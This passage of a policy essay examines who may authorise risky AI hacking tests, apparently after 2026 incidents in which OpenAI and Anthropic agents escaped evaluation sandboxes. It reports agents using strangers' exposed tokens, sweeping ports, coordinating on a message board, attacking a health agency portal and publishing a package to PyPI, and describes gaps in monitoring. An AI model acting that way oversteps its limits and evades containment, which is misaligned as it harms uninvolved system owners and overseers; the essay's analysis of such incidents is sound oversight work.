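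These warrants show that being a public body is not enough. If a spy agency needs a judge's approval to enter a suspect's computer, it is hard to see why a research body could put an innocent programmer's project at risk on its own judgement. Parliament could pass a law allowing the institute to run tests that carry a small risk to strangers, with limits and an outside reviewer. In September its Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a single AI oversight body with statutory powers. The committee was mainly concerned with biometric data and deepfakes, but such a body could also review the institute's tests, so the institute would not approve its own.

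Until then, the parties the institute's agents approached were the ones who could have agreed to its July test. GitHub could have allowed simulated attacks on its platform, and the project's maintainers could have agreed to receive false patches.

### Authority across borders

Even a British statute would have had little authority over a maintainer in Brazil. The same problem arises between governments in the Medicare case. Services Australia could have let OpenAI test the agency's statistics portal on terms that protected the rest of its network, and the responsible minister or the Australian parliament could have set the conditions. If the agent had been likely to reach patients' records, the agency would also have needed a law allowing the test, because the privacy at stake belongs to the patients. No American regulator could have given permission in their place. An American permit could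 only have meant that OpenAI broke no American rule by starting the work.

International law has a precedent for harm that crosses a border. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farmland in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to limit its emissions. Governments disagree about how far this principle applies to harm done through computers.

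Under a later treaty, the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country must notify its neighbours, consult them and let their public comment before it approves a project, such as a nuclear plant, that is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The neighbours have no veto, and the United States has not ratified the treaty. If an AI test involved internet access, a government wouldn't know which countries to notify.

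LawAI points out that the AI Act at least allows European regulators to share information about incidents with their American counterparts. But OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare portal, and the Act would not have required it to tell Australia.

### What official inquiries have found

The clearest official evidence so far is in the documents that reached Australia's parliament in November. They confirm that the Medicare portal had a weakness and that OpenAI's warning came late, but their account of the agent's actions on the server comes from OpenAI itself. They do not show that anyone in Australia had agreed to the test.

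American inquiries have established much less. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* lists an investigation by the state of Alabama but gives no findings. The entry's AI-written summary also conflates the incidents, making it seem that models from Meta and Anthropic attacked Hugging Face alongside OpenAI's. California and Florida have sued OpenAI, but their claims are still allegations.

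Most of what is known about the July attack comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the researchers OpenAI let in. Meta, whose agents also hacked companies after getting internet access by mistake, was still investigating itself in September and had promised to publish more. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that governments need the power to investigate serious incidents. SB 53 doesn't give California's emergency office that power. The office can receive a "short and plain statement" of what happened, but it can't make the developer answer further questions. The state's lawsuit may reveal more, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its managers to testify about who approved the tests.

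## Where the views part, and what the evidence shows

The five views rest partly on moral judgements, which cannot be tested, and partly on factual assumptions about what a developer can foresee, whether tests have to involve the outside world, what rivals do when one company holds back, and what people exposed to the risk would say if asked. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on each of these assumptions.

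### Whether a developer can judge the risk beforehand

Self-authorisation depends most on foresight, because a company can't weigh a danger it doesn't foresee. The other views need some foresight too. Nobody can knowingly agree to a risk the developer fails to describe, the fairness of an exchange depends on the odds, and a company won't spend money to avoid damages it doesn't expect to owe. A public authority would also get most of its information from the applicant.

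OpenAI's agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts two months before the July intrusion. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token, which works like a password, to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens, then created a repository and a small web relay on the platform. OpenAI described both episodes in its August technical report and said it had no evidence linking the later one to the intrusion.

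The team that saw the message board in late May also saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many network entry points to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange notes and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

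OpenAI's leaders didn't understand what these signs meant until late July, about eight weeks after staff saw the first of them. It isn't clear why the on-call staff let the June run continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. METR and Redwood couldn't supply it, because they studied a later week.

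OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The company later found that the monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That finding deserves some caution because it concerns the system OpenAI had in August, after the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the run continued after the June alert led staff to much of the truth.

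OpenAI could have predicted some of the danger from its own results. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. A careful tester could have removed the unsolved tasks, or at least watched them more closely.

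Anthropic had less information, because neither it nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online. The company says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped to reveal the problem. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing, so complaints from victims would not have helped. In an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi add that a fourth breach came to light more than six months after it happened.

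The evidence so far suggests that developers can foresee the general kind of danger but may not know the state of their own systems. A record of forecasts would test this better than another investigation. Before each risky series of tests, a developer could write down its estimate of the chance of an escape and give a copy to an outsider. After a few dozen series, anyone could compare the forecasts with the results, if someone independent had searched the logs for unreported escapes.

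### Whether outsiders need to be exposed at all

If a developer can learn as much from a sealed test as from a live one, nobody has to ask outsiders for consent, pay them or issue a permit on their behalf. Whether this is true matters most to those who want a fair exchange of risks and those who want a regulator, since both would reject a risk that the developer could easily avoid. Developers defend live access by arguing that it makes tests realistic.

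| Setting | Who is exposed | Realism lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed network with a stored copy of the software agents need | Nobody outside, unless the seal fails | Live websites, the newest software and unfamiliar defenders |
| Simulated package registry | Nobody outside, unless an agent gets out | The reactions of real users and scanners |
| Volunteer targets | The volunteers, and people whose data they hold | Surprise; volunteers may also be better defended than most |
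| Live internet | Anyone the agent can reach | Little, but the model may still think it is in a simulation |

Tests without internet access are already common. Anthropic says that most of its hacking evaluations run in environments with no internet connection. Since July, OpenAI has barred its high-risk research from any direct or indirect internet connection, allowing only a service that supplies stored web content. If OpenAI can do this research under that rule, it probably didn't need the connection that its agents exploited in July. In late August, however, some of its work was still paused pending upgrades.

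Sealing a test can also make agents try harder to escape. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent was given a spreadsheet task that referred to Google Drive files it couldn't open. It kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked the package service, one of the few tools it had. Designers therefore need to check that an agent can finish each task with the resources inside the sealed test, or let it report that it can't. OpenAI says it is now training models to recognise broken tasks and stop.

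A simulated registry would have missed some of what happened when Claude Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI. The model needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. A simulation would test that sort of persistence only if its designers thought to include the obstacles. They might also not have anticipated that a security company's scanner would run the package and expose the company's credentials. Publishing to the live registry revealed a real weakness, but the company whose credentials were exposed had never agreed to help.

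Yet the live connection didn't convince the model that its surroundings were real. Mythos 5 didn't recognise the real organisations that certify secure websites, and it took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the scene. Connecting a model to the internet may therefore not show a developer how it behaves when it believes real people could get hurt. Live access is more useful for measuring skill, because a real defence is hard to get past whatever the model believes about it.

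Volunteer targets would keep some of that difficulty. A company could let agents attack a copy of its systems, with a firewall blocking every other address, and not tell its security staff the date so that they react naturally. The main weakness is that companies confident enough to volunteer may not resemble the small firms that an escaped agent could most easily break into.

Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. A developer could inform that discussion by giving the same model the same tasks on volunteers' live systems and on sealed copies of them, then comparing success rates. Detecting a difference between 30 and 40 per cent would take about 350 independent runs in each setting, far fewer than the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. If the results matched, the case for exposing strangers would be very weak. A large difference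 would show how much realism adds, but volunteers' systems might still be able to provide that realism without exposing strangers.

### Whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk

When developers defend deciding for themselves by pointing to rivals, they assume that another company will take up the work they give up. People who worry that strict liability or permits in one country will drive tests abroad make the same assumption. This assumption matters least to someone who insists on consent, because a server's owner can object to OpenAI's test whatever other companies are doing.

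A simple calculation shows when restraint would backfire. Let *p* be the chance that a cancelled test would have caused a break-in, *s* the number of extra tests that rivals run for each one cancelled, and *q* the chance of a break-in from each of those. The total risk rises only if

s × q > p.

If a company cancels 1,000 tests that each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a break-in, rivals whose tests are twice as dangerous would have to add more than 500 tests for the overall risk to rise. They seem to have little reason to do so, since Anthropic doesn't need to run more hacking tests when OpenAI runs fewer. Training is different because a company that trains faster may win customers and investors from one that pauses.

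In late July, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all halted hacking tests. Nobody has shown that another company ran more hacking tests as a result. But each tester was reacting mainly to its own incident, so we can't infer from these events whether a company would follow a rival that paused voluntarily.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training in August is a better test of the argument, but still a poor one. The delays OpenAI reported show that the pause set the company back, but not that a competitor's work became more dangerous. A rival would have had little time to change its plans. OpenAI also had another escape in September, so the pause hadn't removed even the risk from its own work.

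Other people in the industry responded by asking for more restraint. Ravindran and Joshi report that more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for some mechanism to slow the companies down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* welcomed the public support for slowing down as a major landmark. It attributed the reluctance of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to political calculation more than outright opposition. Despite these statements, the companies were still competing. Ravindran and Joshi also mention reports that AISI now gets five days to test a model before its release, down from five weeks. If that is right, competition is already weakening one of the outside checks.

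Experts take the danger of a race seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or states at 17 per cent by 2030, or 7 per cent if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions.

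Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, while society gets the safety benefit. This explains why companies are reluctant to go first, but it also implies that outsiders gain from one company's restraint even when that company loses by it.

The dispute over China is further from resolution. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) notes that President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China will gain an advantage. The American pauses were too brief to test that fear. Settling the dispute would require data on how many risky tests each company ran, how much computing power it used for training and how well it contained its models, before and after a rival's pause. Companies don't publish most of this, but a regulator could collect it in confidence. It would learn most if one company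 announced a pause in advance and maintained it for several months.

### Whether the people exposed would agree

Hypothetical consent matters most to people who think a risk's fairness can replace actual agreement. It also affects what a regulator may claim to do in the public's name. Developers haven't asked outsiders what risks they would accept. An article from The Conversation, republished by Mint, criticizes the lack of a meaningful process for people to discuss how much risk from AI is acceptable.

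Opinion polls are the nearest substitute. Most are about the speed or regulation of AI development, including the February poll in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the June poll in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* covers a Quinnipiac University poll reported around the start of October. The Los Angeles Times article covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre.

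| Poll, 2026 | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | US adults | How fast AI is advancing | Too quickly 63%; about right 19%; too slowly 2%; not sure 16% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely US voters | Whether the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | Yes 86% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 1,277 US adults, online | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%; bad 13%; the rest unsure or no answer |
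| Reuters/Ipsos, same poll | As above | Whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world matters more | Safety 73%; staying ahead 23% |
| Quinnipiac | Americans | What should happen to the development of powerful AI while people assess its safety | Pause 30%; slow down 47%; same pace 14%; faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, October | US adults | How fast AI is developing | Too fast 64%; about right 27%; too slow 8% |

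The wording of poll questions makes a considerable difference to the results. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 per cent wanted a slowdown or a pause, while 55 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing down would be good. Quinnipiac included a reason for slowing down in its answer options, which was to let people assess whether the systems were safe. About a third of Reuters/Ipsos respondents didn't choose either side.

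The summer's break-ins don't seem to have changed opinion about AI's speed much. Pew found 63 per cent saying "too quickly" in February, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent saying "too fast" in October, though only Pew's published answers include "not sure". Americans also have other reasons for wanting AI to slow down. In May, 65 per cent of the 2,064 adults polled by CBS News (2026) expected AI to decrease the number of jobs available in the United States. Someone who fears for her job may say AI is moving too fast without having any view on hacking tests.

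The polls suggest that people would accept AI research with conditions. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30 per cent wanted a pause, and 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China. But 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports similar support in politically contested areas for a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test. These answers count against the claim that the public has tacitly left the decision to developers, but they don't show that people would accept a particular risk once an agency had approved it.

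Experts' estimates of the danger might help people decide, because tests are more valuable if the models are dangerous. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. If companies and governments carried on as before, the average expert put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21 per cent. The figure was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical precautions, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12 per cent, but all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more.

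These figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies. The panel were specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other people, and some had put themselves forward. Each rated only the risks within their expertise, so the number of people assessing each risk ranged from 34 to 163. The definition of catastrophe also covers losses of very different sizes. At the value that Britain's HSE put on preventing a death, a million deaths would be a loss of £1.65 trillion, many times the study's $100 billion threshold. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they included a much stricter definition, of 800 million deaths. The study also didn't cover escapes from tests.

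An outsider couldn't decide whether to agree from an accurate estimate alone. A host that believed the 21 per cent figure might welcome tests that could reveal a dangerous model, or might object to anyone building the model. The panel rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to these risks but gave them at most moderate responsibility for addressing the risks. It assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. However, being responsible for preventing harm doesn't give anyone permission to expose people to it, and the study didn't cover who should have the authority to do so.

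Delangue, of Hugging Face, has gone beyond the requests he made to OpenAI in July. He wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what their agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Such a law would allow testing to continue. But Delangue runs a company that depends on AI research, and a clinic that rents a server might want something different.

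A better survey would explain the proposed test before asking about it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) did this in an August 2025 questionnaire on AI, telling people, for example, that some programs had broken regulations without being instructed to. Such briefing is useful because people's knowledge of AI is "broad, but not deep", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. A survey of server owners in several countries could describe the chance of a break-in, the likely loss, the benefits, any compensation and the sealed alternative, then ask which terms, if any, each owner would accept.

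### A test that needs a live package registry

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an unreleased model can get a disguised package past a public registry's malware checks and onto strangers' computers. The developer says it needs the live registry because nobody can copy the registry's defences and users exactly. Staff would check before publication that the package only reports that it has run, and would delete it after an hour. A firewall would block every address except the registry's. On PyPI, a similar registry, 15 systems ran Claude's package in about an hour.

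If the developer may decide for itself, it needs only its own approval. It would presumably write down the risks, turn on its monitors and name someone who could stop the test. A company whose own rules matched OpenAI's August rules, which bar high-risk work from a live connection, would also have to make an exception or change them. It could do either because it wrote the rules.

If the people exposed must agree, the developer needs permission from the registry's operator and from the owner of every computer that might install the package. On an open registry, the developer can't know who those owners are. The operator could solve this by showing the package only to computers whose owners had signed up. Those owners would also have to be entitled to accept the risk for anyone whose data the computers held. The developer would then lose the unsuspecting users it wanted to study. People who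 insist on consent would accept that loss, and would call off the test if the operator refused.

Those who think a fair risk can replace agreement would want figures. Suppose 15 strangers install the package, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000. Their expected losses are $50 each and $750 in total. Cost-benefit reasoning permits the test if its total benefits exceed $750. A contractualist who considers each person's prospects would compare the $50 with the most any one person gains, so a few cents for each of the developer's shareholders wouldn't justify the test. A contractualist who considers the losses that actually occur would multiply $50,000 by the 1.49 per cent chance that at least one stranger is harmed, and so value the objection at about $745. Hansson would ask whether the strangers benefited from the wider practice of testing, for instance through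 better malware checks, and whether a simulated registry would do nearly as well.

If the developer may go ahead on condition that it pays for any harm, it must first make a promise to pay that strangers can enforce in court, and set aside money or buy insurance to cover it. The $750,000 that 15 full losses would cost isn't enough, because an agent that got past the firewall could do much more damage. The developer would also have to find the people it owed. It would be better for the registry to keep a secure record of downloads and notify the users afterwards than for the package to send back details of each computer that ran it. The second method would be easiest, but collecting those details without permission would itself be an intrusion.

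If a public authority must permit the risk, the developer needs a decision from officials who have examined this particular test. They would probably require a trial on a simulated registry first and have independent engineers attack the firewall. They would also decide whether the live registry was necessary, set a limit on the risk, and put someone outside the company in charge of stopping the test. American and European law doesn't yet provide for such a permit, so a legislature would have to create one before the test could start. Because someone in Brazil could still install the package within the hour, the authority would also have to reach an agreement with other governments or order the registry to offer the package only in the authority's own country.
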